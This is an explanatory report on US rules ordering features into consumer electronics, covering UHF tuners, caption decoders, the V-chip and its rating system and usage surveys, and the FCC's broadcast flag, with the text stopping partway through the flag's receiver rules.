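# US mandates for built-in features in consumer electronics: the V-chip, the broadcast flag and 911 phone location

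## How the United States orders a feature into a device

A built-in feature mandate is a legal rule that allows a company to sell a device or offer a service only if it includes a specified function. The United States has applied such rules to television sets since the 1960s and to mobile phone networks since the 1990s. This report covers three of them, all adopted between 1996 and 2003. The V-chip lets a television read a program's rating and block the program if a parent has chosen to. The broadcast flag was a marker in a digital television signal that would have made receivers restrict redistribution of the program, such as over the internet. Enhanced 911, or E911, sends the caller's number and location with an emergency call.

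All three rules came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates broadcasting, telephony and radio equipment. The V-chip went into new televisions on schedule, but most parents never used it. A court struck down the broadcast flag eight weeks before its deadline. Phone location became a normal part of emergency calling after years of argument over deadlines and accuracy.

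### The parts of a mandate

Most mandates start with a statute. Congress names a kind of device and a function and leaves the details to an agency, which publishes a proposed rule, collects comments from companies and the public, and issues a final rule that manufacturers must follow. For the V-chip, Congress used the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to direct the FCC to require a blocking feature in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more. Twenty-six parties commented, and the final rule was the FCC's *Technical Requirements To Enable Blocking of Video Programming Based on Program Ratings* (1998).

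The rule also needs a technical standard, because a television can react to a rating only if every broadcaster sends it in the same place and the same form. The FCC often borrows a standard from industry. For the V-chip it adopted two Electronic Industries Association documents, EIA-608 and EIA-744, which put the rating on "line 21", one of the lines that an analog broadcast sends between pictures, where viewers do not see it. No commenter proposed an alternative. A standard chosen in advance can also go unused. The FCC once required caption circuitry to be compatible with a cable copy-protection system from the Eidak Corporation, but deleted the requirement because cable systems did not use the technology, according to the Federal Register (1995).

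The next step is to set a deadline, or more often several. The FCC first proposed requiring the V-chip in half of each manufacturer's models by July 1998 and in the rest a year later. Manufacturers replied that a new television takes 18 to 24 months to design, and the FCC accepted that the sets due out in July 1998 were already well into production. It moved the deadlines to July 1, 1999 and January 1, 2000. A phase-in can also start with more expensive products, where the cost of a new component is easier to absorb. When the FCC ordered digital tuners into televisions in 2002, it started with half of the sets of 36 inches or larger, in July 2004, and reached the smallest sets only in July 2007.

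The product must then be checked before it goes on sale. Televisions need only a light check, in which the manufacturer or importer verifies its own sets and keeps the paperwork. The FCC did not require tests of V-chip blocking because it reasoned that a manufacturer could easily establish compliance while designing the set, but it kept the right to ask how a given model complied.

The United States enforces these mandates by banning trade in non-compliant devices. *Public Law 87-529* (1962), which Congress passed to get a second band of channels into televisions, prohibits shipping a non-compliant set across state lines or importing one for sale. The duty therefore falls on manufacturers and importers, and viewers may legally keep old sets. The V-chip rule likewise did not apply to televisions made before July 1999. This spares the public a sudden expense, but a feature spreads only as fast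 as households replace their equipment.

### The partner outside the device

Very few of these features work on their own. A V-chip compares a rating in the signal with the parent's settings. The FCC's rule says that if the broadcaster sends no rating, a new set should not block the program unless the user has changed the default setting. Congress urged the industry to develop ratings voluntarily rather than ordering broadcasters to rate their programs, and executives agreed under political pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011). Broadcasters did not rate news or sports.

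The broadcast flag depended on broadcasters inserting the marker and receivers complying with it. Phone location depends on local 911 call centers having equipment that can receive and display a caller's position. Even if a mobile phone company can locate a caller to within a few meters, a center that can receive only voice cannot use that information.

So a mandate can succeed completely by its own measure, with the feature in every device sold, and still change little.

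### Express authority and inferred power

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Express authority is power that a statute grants explicitly, such as the power to require a certain tuner in televisions. The FCC has also claimed a looser kind of authority, called ancillary jurisdiction, over matters that no statute names, arguing that they relate to duties it does have.

In 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to include digital tuners in televisions. It relied on the 1962 law, which lets it require televisions that can receive "all frequencies" it allocates to television. The Consumer Electronics Association, the manufacturers' trade group, sued. It conceded that these words appeared on their face to cover the order, but argued that Congress had been thinking only of the channels at issue in 1962. The federal appeals court in Washington called that argument meritless and upheld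 the order in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2003).

Eighteen months later the same court struck down the broadcast flag in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, which FindLaw reproduces. This time the FCC conceded that it had no such sentence to rely on and based the whole rule on ancillary jurisdiction, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005). The judges did not decide whether the flag was good policy.

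### UHF tuners, 1962

The tuner law addressed a deadlock in the television market. American television began on the very-high-frequency (VHF) band, channels 2 to 13. In 1952 the FCC opened the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, channels 14 to 83, and assigned channels from both bands to the same cities. Existing sets could not receive the UHF stations.

*The Darkened Channels* (1962), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces what followed. Because UHF stations had small audiences, they earned little from advertising and got the weaker network programs or none. With the popular shows on VHF, people had little reason to buy a costlier all-channel set, and manufacturers had little reason to make one. Mass production never brought the savings the FCC had expected. By May 1954, 127 UHF stations were on the air, but five had closed, and 54 permits to build others had lapsed or been given up. A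 Senate committee later called this a "vicious cycle", a phrase the FCC quoted in its *Review of the Commission's Rules and Policies* (2002) when it argued that digital television was caught in the same cycle.

Another remedy open to the FCC was to move stations until each city was all VHF or all UHF. Owners of VHF stations much preferred a law about receivers, which would leave their channels alone and add roughly $25 to the price of a set. The FCC offered to suspend its plans to move stations in eight areas if Congress passed the bill, and according to the *Harvard Law Review* note, that offer removed most of the serious opposition in Congress. The bill therefore passed partly because it shifted the cost of the remedy from broadcasters to people buying televisions.

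Congress also narrowed the power before granting it. The first draft would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for all televisions. A witness from the manufacturer RCA warned that this could let the FCC regulate television design far beyond the tuner, and the House removed the phrase. The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, then worried that makers would fit tuners that barely worked, and the Senate added the word "adequately" to the requirement that sets be capable of receiving every channel.

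The D.C. Circuit considered that word in *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission* (1980). The FCC had limited the electrical noise that a UHF tuner could add to the picture, and had ordered a tighter limit for later years while admitting that nobody yet knew how to build a production set that met it. The court struck down the tighter limit, holding that the FCC could raise its demands as technology improved but could not require what existing technology could not deliver. Express authority is a more secure legal basis for a rule than ancillary jurisdiction, but it also has limits.

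*Television Digest* (1962) reported that the manufacturers' association negotiated over the start date. It asked the FCC to ban sets manufactured after a certain day, instead of sets shipped after that day as earlier suggested, so that dealers could clear their warehouses. The rule took effect on April 30, 1964, but did not bring a rush of new stations. The trade magazine *Sponsor* (1964) counted fewer than 90 commercial UHF stations and nearly 500 on VHF, with only one new UHF station so far that year. It was far too early to judge the rule, since most homes still had their old sets.

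### Caption decoders, 1990

Closed captions are text that a broadcaster sends with the program and that appears only on a television with a decoder. In the 1980s the decoder was a separate box, and it still cost $180 to $200 in 1993, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (1993). The people most likely to buy one were those who could not follow television without captions.

Congress found in the *Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990* that more than 24 million Americans were deaf or hard of hearing, and that each had to buy and connect a separate decoder to see captions. Manufacturers would soon be able to build decoders into new sets at "nominal cost", and a larger audience with decoders would give broadcasters a reason to caption more programs. The problem resembled the one with UHF, except that most buyers had no use for captions. That difference probably mattered to manufacturers, because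 a company that added the circuit when its competitors did not would have borne the cost for a minority of its customers. A rule that bound every manufacturer removed that disadvantage.

From July 1, 1993, the act required a built-in decoder in every television with a screen of 13 inches or more that was made in the United States or imported for use there. It was more detailed than the 1962 law. Congress wrote the technical standard into the statute, citing a Public Broadcasting System engineering report by number, and extended the trade ban to cover manufacture and assembly. It also gave the FCC 180 days to issue rules and told it to keep captions available as video technology changed. When digital sets arrived, the FCC (2000) relied on the act to require decoders in them from July 2002.

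The V-chip mandate followed this model closely. It had the same 13-inch threshold and used the same line 21, which new televisions already had to read for captions.

### The three cases side by side

UHF tuners and caption decoders gave viewers more to watch or read. The V-chip blocks programs, the broadcast flag was meant to restrict the redistribution of digital broadcasts, and E911 reports a phone user's location. The companies that had to implement these three later mandates were not the main beneficiaries.

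| | V-chip | Broadcast flag | E911 phone location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Blocks programs by rating | Restricts redistribution of marked digital programs | Sends the caller's number and location with a 911 call |
| Who ordered it | Congress in 1996; FCC rule in 1998 | FCC in 2003 | FCC in 1996 |
| Legal basis | Express authority | Ancillary jurisdiction only | FCC's general powers over radio licensees; Congress passed a 911 law in 1999 |
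| Who had to comply | Makers and importers of televisions of 13 inches or more, and of computers that size with TV reception | Makers of digital television receivers, including some computers | Carriers |
| Who benefited | Parents who wanted to limit viewing | Film studios and broadcasters, had it taken effect | Callers and emergency services |
| First deadline | July 1, 1999, for half of models | July 1, 2005 | April 1, 1998, for the caller's number and nearest cell site |
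| Outcome | Makers complied; 15% of parents used it in 2007, by a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites | Court struck it down in May 2005 | In force, with waivers for some carriers and tighter accuracy rules later |

In November 2026 Congress was negotiating over the Chip Security Act. The act would require safeguards against smuggling for exported AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models, as Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. People who want governance functions in such chips have reason to study the older mandates, because chip makers, too, would have to supply a function that their customers did not ask for, and it would achieve little unless officials received its reports and acted on them.

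## The V-chip: the law, the rating signal, the blocking circuit and its use

Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required television manufacturers to build in a blocking feature and pressed broadcasters and cable companies to give their programs ratings that the feature could read. The law was stricter with manufacturers, who could not sell sets without the feature, than with broadcasters, who faced only an advisory committee if they did not comply.

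The text, reproduced in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, opens with Congress's findings, including that the average American child was exposed to 25 hours of television a week and would see about 8,000 televised murders by the end of elementary school. In the last finding, Congress described ratings and blocking technology as a "nonintrusive and narrowly tailored means" of serving a "compelling governmental interest". Courts use nearly the same words to test whether a law that restricts speech is constitutional, so Congress was evidently preparing for a lawsuit.

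Manufacturers had to make sets that let viewers block every program with a given rating. The FCC had to consult them about the starting date, which could be no earlier than February 1998, two years after the act became law.

The act gave companies that distribute programs one year, until February 8, 1997, to write rules for rating "sexual, violent, or other indecent material" and to agree to transmit the ratings. If the FCC found that they had not done so, or that their rules were unacceptable, it would appoint a committee of parents, broadcasters, producers, cable operators and interest groups. The committee would have a year to recommend a system, and the FCC would then issue guidelines based on its advice. The FCC could also require distributors to transmit the rating of any program that had one. The act did not authorize the FCC to rate programs by their political or religious content.

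This threat was limited because the FCC's guidelines would have been recommendations that it could not force anyone to adopt. In a letter to the FCC, Senator Edward Markey, who wrote the V-chip provision as a member of the House, cites the conference report for this, the explanation that House and Senate negotiators attached to the final bill (Markey, 2026). The industry still had reasons to prefer its own system. Many executives feared that they would lose viewers and advertising because of the V-chip, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a system of their own at least let them control the labeling.

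### The dispute over the ratings

Television executives met President Clinton on February 29, 1996, three weeks after the act became law, and agreed to develop ratings. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade group, led the work. He had helped create the movie ratings in 1968, and the television ratings his group proposed in December 1996 followed the same pattern, with six categories based on age. They appeared on screens in January 1997, long before any new set could read them.

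Critics objected that the ratings gave an age but not the reason for it. A parent who saw TV-PG could not tell whether the program contained a fistfight or a sexual joke. Some critics wanted separate letters for sex, violence and language. Others preferred the system that the cable channels HBO and Showtime used, which had ten ratings and separated mild violence from graphic violence. The FCC asked for comments and, according to its *Implementation of Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1998), received 52 formal ones, 3,166 informal ones and more than 400 emails. Most commenters complained that the ratings did not identify sexual, violent or indecent material.

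The industry and its critics settled the matter largely between themselves. The FCC scheduled a public hearing for June 1997, moved it to July and then postponed it indefinitely. On July 10, most of the industry agreed to add letters to the age ratings: S for sexual situations, V for violence, L for coarse language, D for suggestive dialogue and FV for fantasy violence in children's programs. Nine advocacy groups endorsed the agreement, including the American Medical Association and the National Parent Teacher Association. In return, the industry gave outsiders five of the 24 seats on the board that oversees the ratings. It also enlarged the on-screen icon and promised independent research once V-chips were in homes. The industry submitted the revised system to the FCC on August 1 and began using it on October 1.

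| Rating | Audience | Violence at this level |
|---|---|---|
| TV-Y | All children, including ages 2 to 6 | Nothing likely to frighten younger children |
| TV-Y7 | Children aged 7 and older | Mild fantasy or comic violence; FV if it is more intense |
| TV-G | General audience | Little or none |
| TV-PG | Parental guidance suggested | V means moderate violence |
| TV-14 | Many parents would find it unsuitable for children under 14 | V means intense violence |
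| TV-MA | Adults; may be unsuitable for those under 17 | V means graphic violence |

Networks and producers rate their own programs, and a local station can substitute a different rating. The oversight board answers complaints and tries to keep the ratings consistent. A company that rates its own program loses advertising if parents block that program, which is one reason some commenters wanted stronger enforcement than the board could offer.

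Two networks, NBC and Black Entertainment Television (BET), did not add the letters. NBC kept the original age ratings and said it would give more detail in on-screen and spoken advisories. BET declined to transmit ratings at all.

### The two orders of March 1998

On March 12, 1998, the FCC adopted one order on the ratings and another on television sets. For the ratings order, it had to decide whether the industry's system was "acceptable", which the statute did not define. The FCC consulted Webster's dictionary, whose definitions ranged from "worth accepting" to "merely adequate", and decided that a system was acceptable if it met the terms of section 551 and the goals of Congress. It then approved the revised ratings.

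The advocacy group Morality in Media argued that the categories had no objective criteria and that, without NBC, the industry had not really agreed to anything. The FCC replied that if the law required every distributor to take part, one small station could defeat the system by staying out. It considered near-unanimous participation enough, though it admitted that the gaps would make blocking harder for parents.

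The approval also meant that the FCC's power to write rating guidelines never took effect, which became important again in 2026. Congress had granted that power only if the industry failed, and the FCC found that the industry had succeeded. This left the FCC with express authority over the blocking circuit but almost none over the ratings that the circuit needed. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth wrote in a separate statement that "our involvement in programming ratings is now at an end."

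The FCC's technical order set the transmission standards and the two deadlines. The FCC admitted that the second deadline, January 1, 2000, did not fit the manufacturers' design cycle, but kept it so that every new set would have the feature as soon as possible. The FCC had asked for cost figures but included no estimate of the cost per set in the order. Philips asked for an exemption for televisions in hotels, hospitals and schools, arguing among other things that one hotel guest's settings would confuse the next guest. The FCC refused because the statute exempted only small screens.

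The FCC also had to decide how many rating systems a television set must be able to read. A company called OKTV wanted to offer parents independent ratings based on medical and social research, and asked the FCC to make every set accept them. The manufacturer Thomson answered that several systems would confuse parents, and Matsushita warned of extra cost and complexity. The FCC required sets to read only the industry's television ratings and the movie ratings. Manufacturers could add other systems, but parents who distrusted the industry's ratings had no right to a set that could use independent ones.

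Some televisions already let parents block a particular channel at a particular time. The FCC decided that this could not replace the V-chip, because parents would have to study the listings in advance, and a program that moved to another hour would not be blocked. With ratings, a parent would need to set the television only once.

### How the set blocks a program

The rule is section 15.120 of the FCC's regulations, and the 2018 edition appears in the FCC's *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers* (2018). On an analog set, blocking works in four steps:

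1. The network or producer chooses a rating, and the broadcaster encodes it as a small packet of data. An analog picture arrives in two halves, called fields, and the packet travels on line 21 of the second field.
2. The television decodes the packet. The industry standard EIA-744 specifies how the packet represents each age category and content letter.
3. The television compares the rating with the parent's settings, which the parent has entered with the remote control and protected with a password.
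4. If the rating falls in a blocked category, the television mutes the sound, turns the picture black or scrambles it, and removes the captions. Otherwise it shows the program.

The television must block the program as soon as a packet with a blocked rating arrives. It must also hide the program from any small inset picture and silence the second audio channel, which often carries another language. A parent can block by age, by content letter or by both. When a parent blocks one category, the set must be able to block the stricter ones automatically, so that blocking TV-PG also blocks TV-14 and TV-MA. The parent can override this.

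Suppose a parent blocks programs rated TV-14 and above. When a crime drama rated TV-14-V begins, the set finds TV-14 on the blocked list and the screen goes black. The V makes no difference because the age rating alone is enough to block the program.

Another parent, who does not mind coarse language but wants to avoid intense violence, blocks TV-14-V. The set also blocks TV-MA-V, but it shows a TV-14-L comedy. If NBC broadcasts the same crime drama in 1998 with a plain TV-14 rating, the set shows it because the rating has no V.

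| Rating in the signal | Parent blocks TV-14 and above | Parent blocks TV-14-V and above |
|---|---|---|
| TV-PG-V | Shown | Shown |
| TV-14-V | Blocked | Blocked |
| TV-14-L | Blocked | Shown |
| TV-14 without letters | Blocked | Shown |
| TV-MA-V | Blocked | Blocked |
| No rating | Shown, unless the parent has changed the default | Shown, unless the parent has changed the default |

The second parent would have to block the whole TV-14 category to stop the NBC drama, and would lose the comedy too. Commissioner Gloria Tristani raised this problem in a statement attached to both orders, and worried that many parents would not realize that NBC's ratings included no letters. The FCC urged manufacturers to show an on-screen warning when a parent chose letters alone, but did not require one.

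Programs without ratings caused a similar dispute. Broadcasters and studios wanted the rules to guarantee that sets would never block them. A coalition of child-advocacy and medical groups, led by the Center for Media Education, wanted parents to have the option. The FCC gave each side part of what it wanted. Sets let unrated programs through by default, and manufacturers may, but need not, let parents change that setting. Without that option, parents cannot block unrated programs at all. Under the industry's plan, news, sports and advertisements have no ratings of their own. A set that blocks a program will usually block its commercials too, but an advertisement that a local station inserts may get through.

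### The digital version

Digital broadcasts have no line 21, so digital sets needed another format for ratings. In 1998 the FCC expected manufacturers to follow a new standard for the program guide that travels with a digital signal, and gave digital sets the same deadlines as analog ones. The later version of section 15.120 names the standard EIA/CEA-766-A, which provides a table of the rating categories in use and a descriptor that attaches the right values to each program. The television then compares ratings and blocks programs much as an analog set does.

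Unlike the analog rule, the digital rule requires sets to be able to respond to changes in the rating system. If the industry added a new label, a digital television could in principle recognize it, while an analog set would recognize only the 1997 categories.

The FCC also extended the rule to more equipment. In 1998 it had exempted tuner boards sold separately for use in computers, because the boards have no screen and the statute covered devices with screens of 13 inches or more. The later version of the rule includes digital receivers sold without a display. It also applies to widescreen televisions with screens at least 7.8 inches high, the height of a 13-inch screen in the older, squarer shape.

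### How many parents used it

In May 1999 the FCC set up a V-chip task force under Tristani to educate parents and check that networks were sending ratings. According to the Congressional Research Service, most networks were sending them by February 2000, and most of the others planned to start or showed only news or sports. Sets with a V-chip could therefore block most entertainment programs by rating.

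*Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (Kaiser Family Foundation, 2001) provides the best evidence on how parents used the V-chip and the ratings. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy research organization, based it on a telephone survey of parents in May and June 2001, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Its news release (Kaiser Family Foundation, 2001) reported that 40% of parents owned a television with a V-chip. Of those owners, 17% used it to block programs, which came to 7% of all parents. Far more parents, over half, had consulted the ratings to decide what their children could watch.

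The Christian Science Monitor's *TV, kids, V-chips*, which puts the sample at 800 parents, reports that more than 80% of them either had no V-chip television or did not know whether they had one. Fewer than 20%, then, knew they had one. Since 40% had one, more than half of the owners were unaware of it. The 7% rate of use among all parents therefore amounts to more than a third of those who knew they had a V-chip.

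Six years later, the Kaiser Family Foundation surveyed 1,008 parents of children aged 2 to 17 and held six focus groups for *Parents Say They’re Gaining Control Over Their Children’s Exposure to Sex* (2007). Use had doubled to 15% of all parents, or 42% of those who had a V-chip and knew it. These figures suggest that about 36% of parents now knew they had one (15% divided by 42%). Most of the growth since 2001 therefore seems to have come from more parents having a V-chip and knowing it, and much less from greater interest among those who already knew. The comparison is rough, partly because the Congressional Research Service attributes the 42% to the 2007 survey in one passage and to a 2004 survey in another.

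The surveys rely on parents' own reports and might count a parent who tried the V-chip once as a user, so regular use may have been lower. The surveys also don't measure whether children saw less violence. A child could watch a blocked program on an older set in another room, and in 2001 most families still had only older sets.

In April 2007 the FCC told Congress that the V-chip was "of limited effectiveness" in protecting children from violent television, and it reached the same conclusion about the ratings. In 2008 the Child Safe Viewing Act required the FCC to study newer blocking technologies. The FCC reported in 2009 that it had found a variety of tools for different media but none that worked across all of them, and that it lacked good data on how many people knew about or used the tools.

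### Why use stayed low

The best-supported explanation is that many owners did not know they had a V-chip and many parents did not understand the ratings. In the 2007 survey, only 28% of parents with children aged 2 to 6 knew that TV-Y7 meant a program for children 7 and older, and 13% thought it meant the opposite. Only 12% connected FV with violence, while 8% took it to mean "family viewing". Parents who misread the labels this way could easily block the wrong programs.

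Better publicity would have increased use of the V-chip only to a limited extent. If every parent had known about the chip and used it at the same rate as those who did know in 2007, use would have reached 42%. The actual limit was probably lower, because parents who wanted to block programs were more likely to have found out about the chip. Parents' stated intentions are a poor guide to how many would use it. Reason's *When the Chips Are Off* notes that in 2001, 61% of parents with older sets told Kaiser they would use a V-chip if they had one, but only 17% of parents who had one had used it.

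It is harder to tell how much difficult menus contributed. The FCC said in 1998 that blocking should be easy to use, and it set rules for how the categories worked together. It left the security features and most of the remaining design to manufacturers, reasoning that they had "every incentive" to please customers, who could try a set in the store. That incentive was probably weak, because few people would have chosen a television for a feature that the law required in every set and that half of its owners did not know about. Still, 61% of the parents who had used the V-chip by 2007 called it "very" useful, so some parents could manage the menus, though those who gave up during setup may never have counted as users.

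Many parents also distrusted the ratings. In 2007, 39% of parents thought most shows were not rated accurately, while 52% thought most were. Still, half of all parents used the ratings to guide their children's viewing, and most of those who did found them at least somewhat useful. Parents seem to have trusted the ratings enough to consult them, but not always enough to let the V-chip block programs for them. That is reasonable, because a parent can weigh a rating against what they know about the program, while the V-chip acts on the rating alone.

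Finally, some parents did not want to use a blocking device. The Technology Liberation Front's *Distorting numbers in the debate over parental controls* (2007) argues that low use does not make the V-chip a failure, since many families prefer household rules. It cites a 2006 Kaiser survey in which 85% of parents who let their infants and preschoolers watch television had rules about what they could watch. Parents can also switch the set off or stay in the room. These alternatives may help explain why few parents used the V-chip even though many worried about what their children saw. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Media and Public Policy*, a survey of 1,001 parents in the summer of 2004, 60% were "very" concerned about the amount of sex their children saw on television and 53% about the violence.

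The argument about household rules is persuasive when parents are home, but Congress intended the V-chip for times when they were not there to enforce those rules. Tristani described it as "a remote control device with a longer range", for parents who were at work or out for the evening. The surveys show that few parents used the chip, but not how many of the others needed it.

### The free-speech objection

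Broadcasters' first objection was constitutional. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing most speech and, in many cases, from forcing people to speak. A rating is a statement about a program, so a company that must attach one is being made to speak. Producers may also soften their scripts to avoid a TV-MA label if it drives advertisers away. Executives said in 1996 that they would not sue immediately but kept the option open. Organizations including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, published criticism of the V-chip's usefulness or legality. By 2011 the opposition had faded, according to the Congressional Research Service.

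Supporters replied that parents, not the state, decide what to block. Using the V-chip is optional, each family can choose its own limits, and adults can still watch whatever a station broadcasts. This is a strong defense of the circuit, because a feature that only a parent can switch on does not help an official keep a particular program off the air.

It is weaker as a defense of the ratings, because parents do not write them. The ratings' constitutional protection depended on their being voluntary, and the harder officials pushed, the less voluntary they were. Furchtgott-Roth wrote in 1998 that "participation on pain of governmental penalty is simply not willing participation". He praised NBC and BET for resisting political pressure and saw the gaps they left as evidence that the system was voluntary. Tristani, who had voted on the same system, hoped in her statement that day that every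 distributor would come to see the value of taking part. She saw the gaps as a defect that parents would have to work around.

In 2007 the FCC leaned toward more regulation, telling Congress that further measures to help viewers block violent programs would probably survive a constitutional challenge. It said that blocking by viewers and mandatory ratings would burden speech less than other options, but doubted that they would do enough to protect children. The V-chip was easier to defend in court because it left the choice to parents, but this also meant that it gave no protection when parents didn't set it.

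### Streaming apps and the ratings inquiry of 2026

The V-chip rule applies to equipment that receives television signals, and it specifies where the rating is placed in an analog or digital broadcast. Some commenters in 1997 thought the FCC also meant to cover computers playing internet video, but the FCC said it had never intended to. It noted that the V-chip did not work with the formats normally used for internet video, which would not carry encoded ratings anyway.

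That exclusion mattered little in 1998. Today a household can buy a television with a working V-chip and watch mostly through apps, where the rule requires no rating signal for the chip to read. The FCC (2026) acknowledges that streaming companies use the TV ratings, and parents can use whatever controls an app provides. But they may have to set up each app separately, and the television's V-chip settings need not apply to any of them. The mandate still covers new televisions, but the amount of viewing it can affect is shrinking.

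The FCC has lately paid more attention to the ratings than to the blocking circuit. In 2019 Congress asked the agency to report on the accuracy of the ratings and on the board that oversees them. The Media Bureau suggested that the board publicize itself better, tell the public about the complaints it received, hold a public meeting each year and consider spot checks of ratings. On April 22, 2026, the bureau opened an inquiry into whether the board had acted on these suggestions. It asked whether the public knew that the V-chip could block programs, more than 26 years after the chip became compulsory in new sets. It also asked whether the same program received the same rating on broadcast, cable and streaming services, and whether the board needed more faith-based members.

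The question that drew the most attention was whether programs with transgender and nonbinary themes should have different ratings or descriptions. The notice reported complaints from parents that such programs were receiving ratings for young children without any disclosure. Senator Jim Banks and the group Concerned Women for America supported labels for transgender and LGBTQ themes, while 13 Republican state attorneys general proposed a separate system in which viewers would rate programs (Winslow, 2026, *House Dems ‘Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to ‘Censor’ Transgender Content*). In July, 47 House Republicans backed new labels (Winslow, 2026, *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels*).

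Opponents objected on statutory and constitutional grounds. In a joint letter, 68 members of Congress (2026) wrote that section 551 gave the FCC power over ratings only if the industry did not create its own, and that the FCC found in 1998 that the industry had. The advocacy group Free Press also told the FCC that the agency had no authority over a voluntary system. Markey added that the FCC licenses broadcasters and reviews their mergers, so even a request for comments pressures companies that depend on its decisions. He cited two Supreme Court cases on officials who pressure private companies to suppress speech, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) and *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

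The legal argument looks strong under the statute's text, which made the FCC's power depend on whether the industry had acted by February 1997. The House letter also cites a 2024 survey in which 96% of parents were satisfied with the accuracy of the ratings. That figure deserves more caution because the survey came from the board that runs the system, and the parents Kaiser surveyed in 2007 were far more divided. Even if most parents are satisfied overall, some may want information that the ratings leave out.

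FCC Chairman Brendan Carr focused on that last point in his reply. In a September 22 letter to the 68 Democrats, he argued that parents should know when shows for young audiences include transgender or nonbinary themes, and called the Democrats' opposition "an extreme position" (Hearn, 2026, *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content*). If the industry's board adopted a label for these themes, broadcasters could send it to digital sets and parents could use it to block programs. The decision belongs to the board under section 551 as the FCC applied it in 1998.

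## The broadcast flag: a marker that receivers would have had to obey

Most parents ignored the V-chip, but the owner of a new digital television could not have ignored the broadcast flag once a station had marked a program. Viewers would have benefited only indirectly, if the flag had kept expensive programs on free television.

### The problem the studios described

Cable and satellite companies can scramble their channels to control what equipment can show a program and what that equipment may do with it. Over-the-air stations send an unscrambled signal that anyone with an antenna can use. In the analog era this was a modest risk for program owners, because each videotape copy looked worse than the one it was made from. Digital copies lose no quality, so a viewer who recorded a film from a digital station could put a copy as good as the broadcast on a file-sharing network, as people already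 did with music.

Studios and networks told the FCC that without protection they would move their best programs to pay channels. They feared harm to later sales, such as foreign rights, according to the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), the order that adopted the flag. Next TV's *Court Won’t Salute FCC’s Broadcast Flag* reports that Viacom threatened to stop high-definition programming on its CBS network if the FCC did not act.

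In 2003 the online copying of digital broadcasts was mostly a future danger. One commenter estimated that a viewer with an ordinary broadband connection might need four days to upload an hour of high-definition television. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) replied that within a few years, on current trends, downloading a high-definition movie would take less time than watching it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argued that the television programs already online came from analog broadcasts and cable, not from digital stations.

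The FCC conceded that the threat was "not imminent" but acted anyway because of the receivers people would buy in the meantime. Its tuner order was about to put digital reception into millions of sets, and each set sold without protection would stay outside the scheme for as long as it worked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Digital Broadcast Flag* (2003) describes the approach as accepting the equipment already in homes and imposing controls before large video files became easy to share.

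### The drafting group and its dissenters

A private group, the Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup, drafted the scheme. It met from November 2001 to June 2002 and included more than 80 representatives of the film, broadcast, cable, consumer electronics and computer industries. According to the MPAA, the group grew out of long negotiations between the studios and Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba. These five companies, known together as 5C, had already developed their own copy-protection technology. Anyone except the press could join the group, according to Welborn (2005) in *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*.

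The participants agreed on the marker but not on how well devices should resist tampering, how to enforce the rules, or how a protection technology should gain approval, as the FCC (2002) acknowledged when it asked for public comment. The most money was at stake in the approval question, because a company could license an approved technology to manufacturers across the industry but would have little to sell them without approval.

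Before the group's report came out, the television manufacturers Philips, Thomson and Zenith complained in *BPDG* (2002) that the draft "systematically overstates the extent of agreement" and presented some companies' views as those of the whole group. They also rejected the word "consensus", noting that the group had held no votes and had no way to hold one. EFF's *Comments on the Final Report of the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group* (2002) added a dissent, which the Free Software Foundation and Mark Cuban, founder of the television company HDNet, also signed. A spokesman for the chairman of the House commerce committee said a supposed consensus document contained "an awful lot of dissenting opinions", according to Next TV's *Copy-protection report issued*.

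Rodger (2002), in *CCIA statement on BPDG final report*, says that some people saw the group's plan as a way to avoid a broader copy-control bill, the CBDTPA, which had recently reached Congress. Opponents saw the plan as a smaller version of that bill, and EFF's *The Final Report of BPDG* calls it a "mini-Hollings" bill, after the CBDTPA's sponsor, Senator Ernest Hollings. The CBDTPA had not become law when the FCC acted, so the agency had only ancillary jurisdiction.

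### What the FCC chose in November 2003

The FCC adopted the flag on November 4, 2003, and gave manufacturers until July 1, 2005, to comply. It had considered two other methods. Encrypting the broadcast signals would have protected programs better, but every digital set already sold would have needed new equipment to show them. A watermark hidden in the picture itself would have survived conversion to analog and back, but the FCC judged that technology too immature.

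The flag was cheap and quick to introduce. Thomson told the FCC that the feature would cost manufacturers very little if they could use existing protection technologies, and Zenith expected a very small cost for its sets with digital outputs. Older sets would keep working because the signal stayed unscrambled, but this also meant they could ignore the flag.

### How a receiver would have handled a marked program

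The rules attach to the demodulator, the part of a receiver that turns the radio signal into a stream of data. A marked program would have gone through these steps:

1. The station decides whether to mark the program. The flag is a short series of bits in the tables of program information that travel with a digital signal. The technical standard left room for further instructions, but the FCC barred stations from sending them, so the flag could only ask for control of redistribution.
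2. The receiver looks for the flag. Until it has looked, it must treat the program much as if the flag were there. Otherwise a manufacturer could have escaped the rule by building a receiver that never checked.
3. The receiver shows the program and may pass it to other equipment only by permitted routes. These include any analog output, a digital output with an approved protection technology, and a cable-style signal that still carries the flag.
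4. The receiver may make a digital recording if it ties the recording to itself, so that no other product can play it, or if it uses an approved recording method. The rules set no limit on the number of copies.

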